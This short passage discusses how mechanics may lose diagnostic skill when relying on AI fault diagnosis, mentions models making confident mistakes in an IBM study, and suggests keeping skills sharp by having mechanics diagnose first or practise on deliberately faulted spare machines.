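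Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few mechanics can still judge a bearing by ear as well as their predecessors did, but a vibration sensor does it better. If AI diagnosis becomes much more reliable than a mechanic's, a plant may gain more from correct everyday diagnoses than it loses on rare failures. The danger is greater while AI is good enough for people to stop practising but still makes confident mistakes, as the best models did when IBM researchers reversed the conditions in their alarm questions.

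Mechanics could write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI model's. This would keep them in practice and show the plant which diagnosis is right more often on its own machines. It takes a few minutes per fault, though, and a supervisor may not want to wait while the line is stopped. Airlines solve this by having pilots practise failures in simulators. A plant could do something similar during a planned shutdown by loosening a wire on a spare machine and asking a mechanic to find the fault without help.
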